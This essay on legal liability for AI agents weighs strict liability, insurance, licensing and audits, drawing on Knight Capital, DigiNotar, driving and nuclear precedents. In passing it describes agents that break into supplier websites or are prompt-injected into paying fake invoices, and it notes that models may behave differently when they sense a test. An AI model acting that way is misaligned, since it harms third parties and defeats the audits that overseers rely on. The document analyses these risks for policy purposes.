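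Strict liability is still not easy to establish elsewhere. The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 case in which a reservoir burst through an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owner had to pay even though he wasn't at fault. English courts have since confined the rule to harm to neighbouring land, so it does little to help a business whose server an agent has entered. Germany mostly leaves strict liability to the legislature, and in Australia, where the Medicare breach happened, courts hardly use it.

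Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers they consider socially useful. His doubt seems justified, and it applies at least as strongly to operators. A judge who hesitates to call OpenAI's work abnormally dangerous is unlikely to apply that label to a furniture wholesaler's use of an AI agent.

### Animals and employees

The law on animals offers a closer comparison for agents that enter other people's systems. A farmer whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land generally has to pay for the damage, even if the farmer wasn't careless. Keepers of wild animals are also strictly liable. Under the traditional rule, dog owners are strictly liable only if they knew the dog was dangerous, but many American states now make them pay for a first bite too.

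An agent that gets past a supplier's login resembles a cow that gets through a fence, since its operator put it to work and could have confined it better. But applying this analogy in court would take a statute or a bold judge. The analogy also doesn't cover an agent that uses its authorized access badly. The traditional dog rule would bring back the problem of unwelcome test results, because an operator who didn't know about earlier attacks would be safer in court.

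A critic in Lawfare objects that comparing AI to wild animals or children draws attention away from the people who make it, and prefers a negligence standard for that reason. The objection applies mainly to developers, because an operator didn't train the model and its relationship to the agent looks something like an animal keeper's.

Employment law may be the best basis for strict operator liability. An employer generally pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee well. That rule already covers most of what a human bookkeeper might do with the wholesaler's passwords, so it seems odd for the wholesaler to escape liability by replacing her with software.

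An employer is liable for what an employee does only if the employee committed a wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that courts generally cannot say whether an actor behaved illegally unless the law recognises that actor, and it doesn't recognise AI systems. An agent with no duty to stay out of a supplier's website hasn't broken one by entering it, so its operator would not be liable under this rule.

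The institute, a think tank, proposes making agents "legal actors" with duties but no rights. Alternatively, a statute could require courts to ask whether the agent's action would have been a wrong if a human employee had done it. This is simpler because it gives software no legal status. Courts would still have to decide what to expect of an agent that reads contracts much faster than a person but is much worse at noticing strange requests.

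The forum post similarly proposes that whoever deploys a model should answer for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, under both criminal and civil law. Courts would consider whether the AI had intent. One commenter replies that an owner should pay the medical bills when his dog bites someone, but that the law shouldn't treat him as if he had bitten the victim. This is a strong objection to criminal liability, but it doesn't undermine the civil proposal. The post uses "deploying" to mean running the model. Anthropic would therefore be responsible for Claude even when it runs Claude on rented computers, and a wholesaler that uses Claude over the internet would mostly escape liability.

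The table shows how the three routes, and a new statute, would treat an operator that had taken reasonable care.

| Route | The agent breaks into a supplier's website | The agent pays a convincing fake invoice with a client's money |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Probably not liable, because there is no physical harm | Not liable, for the same reason |
| Animals | Liable if a court accepts the comparison with straying cattle | Not liable, because the agent had permission to pay |
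| Employment, judging the agent as if it were human | Liable | Probably not liable, because a careful bookkeeper might have paid it too |
| A statute imposing strict liability on operators | Liable | Liable |

The employment rule would fill most of the gap that Gabriel Weil described, in which nobody is liable for an agent's break-in. It would not produce all the effects in Shavell's model, because the operator still wouldn't pay for accidents that a careful human might also have caused.

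### Should the operator or the developer pay?

The operator decides what the agent can access and how many tasks it runs. The operator can also add a confirmation step, lower a payment limit or give the job back to a person, and it keeps the profit when the agent works well. On Shavell's reasoning, the party that controls both how much care is taken and how much the agent is used is the natural one to hold liable.

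But only the developer can retrain the model. Suppose retraining would halve the remaining risk for $1 million, and the developer's customers send 100 million emails a year like those in the example. Retraining would then prevent $5 million of harm a year. A wholesaler sending 20,000 of those emails would save $1,000 a year, so it would never pay for the retraining on its own. The developer also sees failures from many customers, while each operator sees only its own.

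In theory, it doesn't matter much whether the victim can sue the operator or the developer. If operators had to pay for every accident, they would offer up to $0.05 more per email for a model with half the risk, and developers would compete to supply one. If developers had to pay, they would raise their prices or refuse customers who gave agents too much access.

Both parts of this theory depend on information that the wholesaler and the developer may not have. The wholesaler can't tell a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, because measuring either reliably would take far more test runs than it can afford. The developer often can't see which accounts a customer has connected, and if it charges everyone the same, careful operators will pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

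Contracts can also stop the cost from reaching the developer. The Future of Life Institute says leading developers routinely use their contracts to pass liability to businesses with limited ability to test the models. Operators' liability would then put little pressure on the developer, the only company that could fix the fault.

Anat Lior told Axios that the leading labs are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host and deploy models when their choices contribute to harm. The Institute for Law & AI argues in a commentary for strict liability on labs, at least for harm from systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. It uses the same economic reasoning as Shavell, that people do too much of a risky activity when others bear the harm. A proposed federal framework described in The Fulcrum would instead exempt developers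 from responsibility when a third party misuses their tools. If a prompt injection counted as misuse, developers would escape liability for a weakness they are best placed to reduce.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill from 2025, tries to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face strict liability among other claims. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. This works better when the model is faulty than when the deployer grants access carelessly, because a solvent developer shouldn't have to pay for the wholesaler's decision to give its agent the main banking password.

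There is a good argument for letting victims of ordinary accidents claim from the operator first, since they may not know which model the agent ran. The operator could then recover from the developer if the fault lay in the model. This would work only if the law stopped developers from excluding such claims in their standard terms. Operators would also need access to the developer's records to prove their claims.

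### Two proposals that bind developers

Neither of the main proposals for strict liability would bind the wholesaler. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the draft aims to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents.

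The draft is stricter than the Hawley–Murphy bill because reasonable care would be no defence. It would also cover more than hacking, and would help people like the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list, since that customer had no contract with anyone involved. But much depends on how far a developer's responsibility extends once others have built software around its model, as OpenClaw's makers did in that case.

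The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. It avoids the argument about blasting by declaring the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous. A developer would be covered if it had used more than a set amount of computing power in training, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, and controlled a sufficiently capable model. It would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

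- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure or of comparably vital assets
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Several smaller events within a year could count together towards the totals for death and injury. All frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Developers couldn't argue that the model had acted on its own, and couldn't use contracts to make their customers cover the cost.

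The bill exempts operators, companies that build products on a model, cloud providers and ordinary users, unless they are part of the developer's group. The exemption covers only liability under the bill, so a careless operator could still face a negligence claim. OpenAI could not use the exemption for its own tests, because it was both developer and operator in them.

None of the incidents described so far appears to have caused harm on this scale. Reaching $1 billion would take 200,000 losses of $5,000, and even then a court might not count misdirected payments as property damage. The ARCH Act would apply to disasters and leave everyday losses from agents with passwords and payment access to other laws.

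The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint liability across the AI supply chain.

| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | Does reasonable care protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | No |
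| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm only | No |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers as manufacturers, and others in the supply chain | Harm from a defective frontier model | The main issue is whether the model was defective |
| Strict liability for operators | Whoever put the agent to work | Any harm the agent caused to others | No |

Strict liability for operators is still mostly an idea. A legislature that wanted to try it could start with operators of agents that have unrestricted credentials, because those operators chose a level of access at which nothing outside the model limits the damage.

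### When the operator cannot pay

Strict liability works as intended only if the operator can pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm treats the loss as if it were only as large as those assets, and so takes too little care.

Suppose a start-up with $50,000 runs an agent that maintains clients' databases. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent will destroy data worth $1 million. Proper backups would cost $3,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. Expected annual harm would fall from $10,000 to $1,000, so the backups are worth buying.

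The start-up can lose no more than $50,000, so the backups would reduce its expected payments from $500 to $50. It would spend $3,000 to save $450. A rival with $2 million would save the full $9,000, so it would buy them.

Under strict liability, an operator in this position needs at least $333,000 in assets before the backups are worth their cost. Under negligence, the figure is $300,000, because an operator with backups would avoid liability altogether instead of facing it less often. Strict liability is therefore worse at encouraging care among operators with few assets, though the difference is small in this example. Both rules also let the start-up take on too much work, since it faces at most $500 of the $10,000 of harm it can expect to cause.

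A rich company can create the same problem deliberately by putting its agents in a subsidiary with almost no money. A commenter on the forum post predicted that individuals would also set up companies just to contain the liability. A law could make a parent company liable for agents it controls, and could also require proof of funds before an agent starts work.

### Insurance, bonds and caps

Compulsory insurance could restore the start-up's incentive to buy backups. An insurer that could check for backups would charge at least $10,000 a year without them and $1,000 with them. Spending $3,000 on backups would then save $9,000 on the premium. If the insurer couldn't check, it would charge the same either way, and the start-up would have no reason to buy backups. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, similarly finds that compulsory cover tends to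 improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

An insurer can easily confirm that a bank rejects payments over $500 or that a backup restores properly, but it would struggle to check whether an employee reads each request before approving it. Audits could therefore make insurance work better, and insurers would have reason to take the results seriously because their own money would be at risk.

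Requiring the start-up to hold $1 million in assets would also solve the incentive problem, but it would probably drive the start-up out of the market. That would be a loss if the work earned $5,000 a year before safety costs, because the backups and remaining harm together cost only $4,000. Shavell warns that financial requirements can exclude people who ought to take part. Requiring insurance excludes fewer of them, if insurers will sell it at a reasonable price.

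In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) find that banning judgment-proof people from an activity can be the best policy when they can affect how much harm an accident does. Shavell had considered people who affect how often accidents happen. Operators of agents have unusual control over the amount of harm because they choose the payment limit and how many files the agent can reach. A regulator could let an operator with few assets run an agent with a $500 payment limit but not one with unrestricted access.

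A bond is simpler than insurance. The operator deposits money, or pays a surety company to guarantee it, before the agent starts work. This suits risks with a known maximum loss, such as payments under a daily limit enforced by a bank. A cash bond preserves the operator's incentive to prevent harm because the operator pays claims from its own money, but it ties that money up. It is a poor fit for the start-up's database work, because the interest lost on a $1 million deposit would be far more than the expected harm from a 1 in 100 risk.

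Caps on damages make insurance easier to sell, because the insurer knows the most it could have to pay. But caps can recreate the judgment-proof problem for companies with plenty of money. If the law capped damages at $250,000, the backups would save the rich operator only $2,250 a year in expected liability, so it would not spend $3,000 on them. With a $500,000 cap, they would save it $4,500, so it would buy them. A legislature that capped damages would have to require the most important precautions separately.

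An insurance requirement won't cover every victim, because some operators will ignore it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on AI liability, treats quick relief for victims as a separate aim from assigning blame. A fund financed by a levy on operators could pay victims whose operator was uninsured or impossible to find. But if every operator paid the same levy, the fund would not encourage them to be more careful.

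### What insurers will cover

Compulsory cover works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and some have been moving away from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

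The general liability exclusions may matter less for AI agents than they seem to. Those policies mainly cover physical injury and damage to tangible property, and their standard wording defines tangible property to exclude electronic data. A wholesaler whose agent deleted a client's accounts might have had no cover even before 2026. It would more likely rely on its cyber, crime or professional liability policies, which could raise new disputes. For example, a crime policy that covers fraud against employees might not pay when the fraudster deceives an AI agent.

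Insurers' main worry is that many customers could suffer losses at once. Insurance normally works because customers' losses are largely independent, as when a fire at one business doesn't cause fires at thousands of others. But if ten thousand wholesalers use the same model, one bad update or successful prompt injection could cause losses at all of them in a single night. At $5,000 each, claims would total $50 million, even if the risk to any single customer had looked tiny. Strict liability for operators would send more of these claims to insurers, which might respond by limiting their total exposure to each developer's models.

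Some companies already sell insurance for certain AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines a safety standard for agents with independent audits and insurance. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London the same year, and the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. These products have mostly served businesses willing to undergo an assessment, so a law that forced every small operator to buy cover immediately could leave many without an insurer.

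### What a licence or audit should be worth in court

A law that required both a licence and payment for harm would have to decide whether the licence affects liability. Suppose a certificate requires the wholesaler's $0.10 confirmation step but doesn't mention the $0.02 software check. The certificate could affect a claim in three ways.

| Effect of the certificate | Careful operator's cost per email | Incentive to add the $0.02 check |
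|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour: a certified operator isn't liable | $0.10 | None |
| Presumption of care: a certified operator isn't negligent unless the victim proves otherwise | $0.10, plus a small risk of losing in court | Weak, because the victim would have to discover the check and show that it was necessary |
| No effect, under strict liability | $0.17 | Strong, because the check saves $0.05 |

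A safe harbour gives operators a strong reason to get certified and let auditors in. It also gives them certainty, which may matter a lot to a small business that can't afford a lawsuit. But once they have the certificate, the safe harbour gives them no reason to take extra care, and they will look for the certifier with the easiest test. Victims bear the harm from risks that the certifier overlooked. That seems a poor arrangement for agents, since models can behave differently when a situation looks like a test, and a certificate can be out of date after the next update.

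Some American legislators favour safe harbours. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others offer protection to companies that follow risk management practices such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would protect developers whose products are used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, according to PYMNTS, a developer would have to publish key design specifications and a model card describing the model's abilities and limits. These disclosures would help a lawyer choose an AI tool, but they wouldn't fix the weaknesses they describe, and the bill would leave more of the risk with her.

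Replacing liability with regulatory compliance is safer when the regulator knows the product well. Scientific American's *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?* notes that federal rules have already replaced some kinds of liability for medical devices, and suggests that regulatory standards could do the same for AI. A regulator can examine a device's design before sale, but it would know much less about an invoice agent whose permissions a wholesaler can change in a minute.

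Victims can still rebut a presumption of care. If the wholesaler had a certificate but ignored three warnings from its bank, the supplier could use the warnings to prove negligence. A presumption can also favor the victim. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and, for those just below them, a presumption of negligence that a defendant could rebut with evidence. Applied to operators, that presumption would make the wholesaler produce its logs and explain its precautions, rather than leave the supplier to guess what they were.

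Courts already give some weight to safety rules without any new presumption. According to an article in Lawfare, courts often treat breach of a law designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Failure to follow industry safety standards also counts strongly against a defendant. An operator that ran an agent without a required licence, or ignored a failed audit, could therefore find a claim much harder to defend under ordinary negligence law.

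If the certificate had no effect on liability, the operator would keep its incentive to improve but lose one reason to seek an audit voluntarily. Cheaper insurance could give it another reason. If an audit cut the start-up's premium by $9,000 by showing that its backups worked, the start-up would pay for the audit without any promise of immunity. It would also have a reason to keep the backups working between audits, because a large claim would raise its next premium.

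There are good reasons to use licensing and liability together. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the victim is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. An operator knows more than a regulator about what its agent does each day, which favours liability. But small operators may be unable to pay, and victims may never discover a leak or may find a small loss too expensive to pursue, which favours rules that apply before harm occurs. A regulator could require payment limits and proof of funds while leaving the operator liable for any remaining harm.

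## What happened when earlier technologies were licensed, audited or insured?

Other fields have long used licences, audits and compulsory insurance. Automated trading is the closest comparison to AI agents, because for decades trading software has been able to spend a firm's money faster than anyone could check the transactions. Website certificates, cars, nuclear power and the licensed trades are less similar, but they provide evidence on questions that automated trading doesn't cover, such as whether a training course prevents accidents and who pays after a disaster.

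### Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software made about 4 million trades when it was supposed to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million on the trades, or roughly $10 million a minute.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the sequence of errors in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

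1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation.
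4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server. It kept sending trades to the market because the counter no longer told it to stop.
5. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven good servers, which then began doing the same thing.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error described as "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts. The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. The limit therefore couldn't block an order, just as an instruction never to pay more than £500 couldn't block a larger payment by the furniture wholesaler's agent.

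### The rule Knight had already broken

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and Knight had been subject to parts of it for more than a year. It covers brokers that can send orders to an exchange or that let customers do so through their connection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires such a broker to:

- reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
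- reject orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates
- keep these financial checks under its own direct and exclusive control
- review the controls at least once a year and document the review
- have its chief executive certify every year that the controls comply

The checks on each order work regardless of what caused it, so nobody has to predict how the software might fail. A functioning capital limit would have stopped Knight's router even though nobody at the firm remembered Power Peg.

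The annual review and the certificate did much less. In its first assessment, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send bad orders.

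In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The wording was a drafting error that he didn't notice. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements, all believing that the firm complied.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. It also bore the far larger trading loss itself, so strict liability could hardly have given it a stronger reason to be careful about its own trades. In Shavell's models, an operator compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Knight never made that comparison because it didn't know the danger existed, though a second technician could have found the missed server in minutes.

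### What the trading rule achieved

In November 2011, the market access rule began requiring brokers to check clients' orders against credit and capital limits before sending them on. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* provides good evidence that trading costs fell as a side effect. The checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Other traders then had more time to update their prices when news arrived, so they lost less to faster rivals. No study appears to have measured how many accidents the rule has prevented.

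Compulsory checks therefore don't always make a market more expensive. But the saving came from slowing a race between traders. A wholesaler paying its suppliers isn't in a race, so the checks would protect it without producing that saving.

Complying with the rule looks affordable. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC estimates that 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year on it. With hardware and software, this comes to about $46 million a year industry-wide, or about a tenth of Knight's loss. The estimate may leave out much of the original cost of building the checks.

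Large errors still happen, including under Britain's separate rules. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The FCA found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Better Regulation reports that the trader was able to override the pop-up warnings, and that two regulators fined the firm more than £60 million in total.

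Citigroup's automatic blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken order, while its warnings relied on the person who had just made the mistake to notice it. Approval prompts for an agent's payments have a similar weakness. Brokers can at least review how often staff dismiss warnings. Nasdaq's Texas exchange fined TD Securities $85,000 partly because the firm had no adequate system for doing so until July 2025, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*.

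Inspectors still find basic faults, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, lists several in its *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels or exempt certain types of order. Others rely on a vendor's controls without understanding them, or keep no record of what their annual review covered. These professional firms have had fifteen years to learn one rule, so a regulator shouldn't expect a furniture wholesaler to do better if it only has to fill in a form and nobody inspects it.

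### An exam for the people behind the algorithm

American brokers also have something like a user's licence. Since January 2017, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) has required the person mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm to pass an exam and register. The same applies to whoever supervises the algorithm from day to day. Junior programmers on the team are normally exempt.

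Even if a broker buys an algorithm and doesn't change it, the employee who monitors it must register, and the broker remains responsible for what it does. This is more practical than examining everyone who uses AI. A bookkeeping firm could put one qualified person in charge of its agents' permissions, and her colleagues could use the agents without taking an exam.

In May 2026 the retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to trade and make card purchases (Robinhood, 2026). In a letter to the SEC with five other members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026) pointed out that brokers offering such services state in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. They asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent changes any of the broker's duties.

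FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral and continue to apply when firms use AI, according to Ruppert in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. On that reasoning, a broker would still have to check an agent's order against its limits before sending it to an exchange. These checks would stop an agent that sent millions of orders by mistake, but not one that lost a customer's savings through a hundred trades of ordinary size.

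The comparison with agents also has limits. Every share order has a price and a quantity, so a computer can reject one that is too large, but nobody can set a similar limit for an email that contains confidential prices. The rule also covered about 500 brokers that were already registered and had to hold capital, whereas most agent operators are unknown to any regulator.

### DigiNotar passed its audits

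When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that the encryption key it received belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. In 2011 almost any authority on the list could issue a certificate for almost any website, so an attacker who broke into a small Dutch authority could impersonate Google to users in Iran.

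A hacker reached the outer web servers of DigiNotar, the certificate authority, on 17 June 2011 and its secure network on 1 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. The attack produced 531 false certificates and may have exposed up to 300,000 Iranian users, iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reported. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cyber-security agency ENISA, describes almost two months of eavesdropping on email and web browsing in Iran. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities about the break-in.

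The accounting firm PwC had audited DigiNotar and certified it under a European standard for certificate issuers, and the Dutch government used its certificates for official websites. Yet the security company Fox-IT, which investigated the attack, found that a single weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates.

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 internal segments, but it didn't strictly enforce the boundaries and its firewall allowed many exceptions, according to CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise*. An auditor who looked only at the design on paper could have missed this. To find it, the auditor would have had to try to get from one segment to another, just as the wholesaler's auditor has to attempt a payment of £501.

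### Browsers ended the company

In late August an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in the Chrome browser, which had its own list of authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Within days the makers of the main browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which made its certificates almost worthless. The company was bankrupt by 20 September, without a regulator having to take it to court first.

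This penalty is unusually fast and powerful, but it hurts bystanders. Dutch government websites suddenly needed new certificates, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give them time. The penalty also did not help the Iranians whose email had already been read.

Browser makers have found it harder to punish large certificate authorities. After repeated failures by Symantec, one of the largest issuers, Google decided in 2017 that Chrome should stop trusting its certificates. Rejecting them all immediately would have broken a large part of the web, so Google did it in stages until late 2018. A bank that wanted to exclude a faulty but very popular AI agent would have the same problem.

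Browsers also made it easier to catch mistakes. Since 2018 Chrome has required certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs where any later change can be detected, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), Kumar and colleagues found that technical errors had become much rarer since 2012 and affected only 0.02% of certificates issued in 2017, though many small authorities still made them regularly. Because the study counted faulty certificates rather than break-ins, it is better evidence that authorities worked carefully than that they were secure.

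A registry that issued identifiers to AI agents would effectively be a certificate authority. Anyone who broke into it could give a criminal's agent the identity of an honest company. Browsers are a good model for policing such a registry, because the few companies that make them can withdraw trust from a certificate authority almost everywhere at once. Banks and card networks could do the same for agents that make payments, although the networks would lose fees.

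### Cars: the plate came before the test

Britain introduced number plates and driving licences in 1903. These identified drivers but did not show that they could drive, because a licence cost five shillings and required no test. Parliament made insurance against injuring other people compulsory in 1930 and required new drivers to pass a test from 1935.

Number plates, driving licences and insurance now work as one system. The plate links a car to its registered keeper, and the licence links a driver to a record of offences. Insurance pays the victim even if the driver is poor. A police camera can read a plate and check it against a database of insured vehicles in seconds, without stopping anyone. The equivalent for an AI agent would be an identifier that a bank could use to look up the operator and its insurance before accepting a payment.

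It's hard to tell how much Britain's original driving test achieved. Road deaths fell from 7,343 in 1934 to 6,502 in 1935, but a 30 mph speed limit in towns also began that year.

The evidence on graduated licensing is much better. New drivers start with restrictions, such as no driving late at night or with several teenage passengers, and lose them after gaining experience. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 studies for the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles evidence on health. In the first year, crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15%, and crashes that caused injuries fell by about 21%.

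Using American data, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that graduated licensing with strong restrictions was associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, but 12% more among 18-year-olds, compared with no graduated licensing. There was no clear change for ages 16 to 19 combined. One possible reason for the increase at 18 is that some teenagers waited until that age, when many restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with less practice.

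A similar scheme for agents could begin with read-only access and allow payments after some months without a serious error. This would limit the damage while the operator learned how the agent behaves. But a developer can replace an agent's model overnight, and its safe record may then be a poorer guide to its behavior than a teenager's year of safe driving. Operators could also avoid the restricted stage, as some teenagers apparently did, for example by buying an agent that another company had already taken through it.

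Classroom training has a poor record by comparison. Ker and colleagues reviewed 24 trials of extra education for licensed drivers and found no good evidence that it reduced crashes. That counts against *The AI Driver's Licence*, which relies on an online course and an exam. The part of graduated licensing that worked was the restrictions on what beginners may do, and a payment limit restricts an agent in the same way.

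### Uninsured drivers and unsafe cars

Nearly every American state requires car insurance, but the Insurance Research Council, an industry research body, estimated that about 15% of drivers had none in 2023. The share ranged from about 6% in Maine to 28% in Mississippi. Britain checks more systematically by comparing its vehicle register with insurers' records and writing to registered keepers who appear to have no cover. Police can seize an uninsured car. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, pays victims of uninsured or untraced drivers.

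Insurance compensates victims, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers, but that wider coverage led to more road deaths. They argue that insured drivers take less care because they expect to pay less for an accident. Insurers can counter this by raising a driver's premium after a crash.

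Regular inspections may improve safety less than people expect. New Jersey stopped inspecting ordinary cars for mechanical faults in 2010, and Hoagland and Woolley (2018) found no resulting rise in accidents caused by such faults. Drivers notice many of these faults themselves, such as weak brakes. An operator has no similar way to notice that its agent has too many permissions, so audits of agents may be more useful than inspections of cars.

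Rules for manufacturers have probably mattered at least as much as rules for drivers. The US road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of these, and they work only if the manufacturer fits them and the driver fastens them. AI agents likewise need precautions from both the developer and the operator.

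### Nuclear power: a licence for the plant and the people

An accident at a nuclear plant can harm people many miles away who never agreed to the risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore licenses each plant, normally for 40 years at first, and separately examines and licenses the people who work the reactor's controls. It also bases inspectors at the plants. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

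Nuclear reactor licensing is the model for the strictest tier of agent licence, which would require individual approval and a named person able to stop the machine. This is practical for reactors because America has fewer than a hundred large power reactors, and they stay in one place and change slowly. A regulator could give similar attention to a few developers' tests of dangerous models, but not to every business that gives an agent a password.

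Many countries make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident regardless of fault, and protect the reactor's supplier from liability. The United States reaches a similar result through insurance that reactor owners pay for. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 set up this insurance, which pays the public's claims whichever company is legally at fault. It also covers the storage and transport of nuclear material, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

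The money comes in two layers:

1. The owner of the plant buys $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The requirement rose from $450 million in January 2024.
2. If claims exceed that amount, every reactor in the pool contributes up to $165.9 million, including a 5% surcharge. With the 95 reactors mentioned in the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, this comes to about $15.8 billion.

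Together the two layers provide about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability is capped at that amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If damages exceeded that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Victims might also have to wait, because no reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year and collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years.

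### Each owner pays for the others' accidents

The second layer gives every owner a reason to care how its competitors run their plants, because they would all share the bill for a disaster. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plant.

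A pool of AI operators would be less reliable than the nuclear pool, which works because an accident at one reactor normally leaves the owners of the other 94 able to pay. Operators that use the same model could all face claims on the same day. A pool of developers with different models might be more reliable, as long as the same attack didn't work on all of them.

Protecting suppliers is also harder to justify for AI. A company that buys a reactor has engineers to examine the design and lawyers to negotiate with the manufacturer. A wholesaler that uses an AI model can't do either, so copying the nuclear rule would make it pay for faults it couldn't have found.

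No American nuclear accident has yet used up the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island produced the most claims, with payments of about $71 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. This record is reassuring about small and medium accidents but is weak evidence about very large ones. American power reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years. By the same arithmetic as for an agent's clean test runs, we can conclude only that an accident big enough to use up the first layer happens less than about once in 1,500 reactor-years. With 94 reactors, one could still happen as often as every 16 years.

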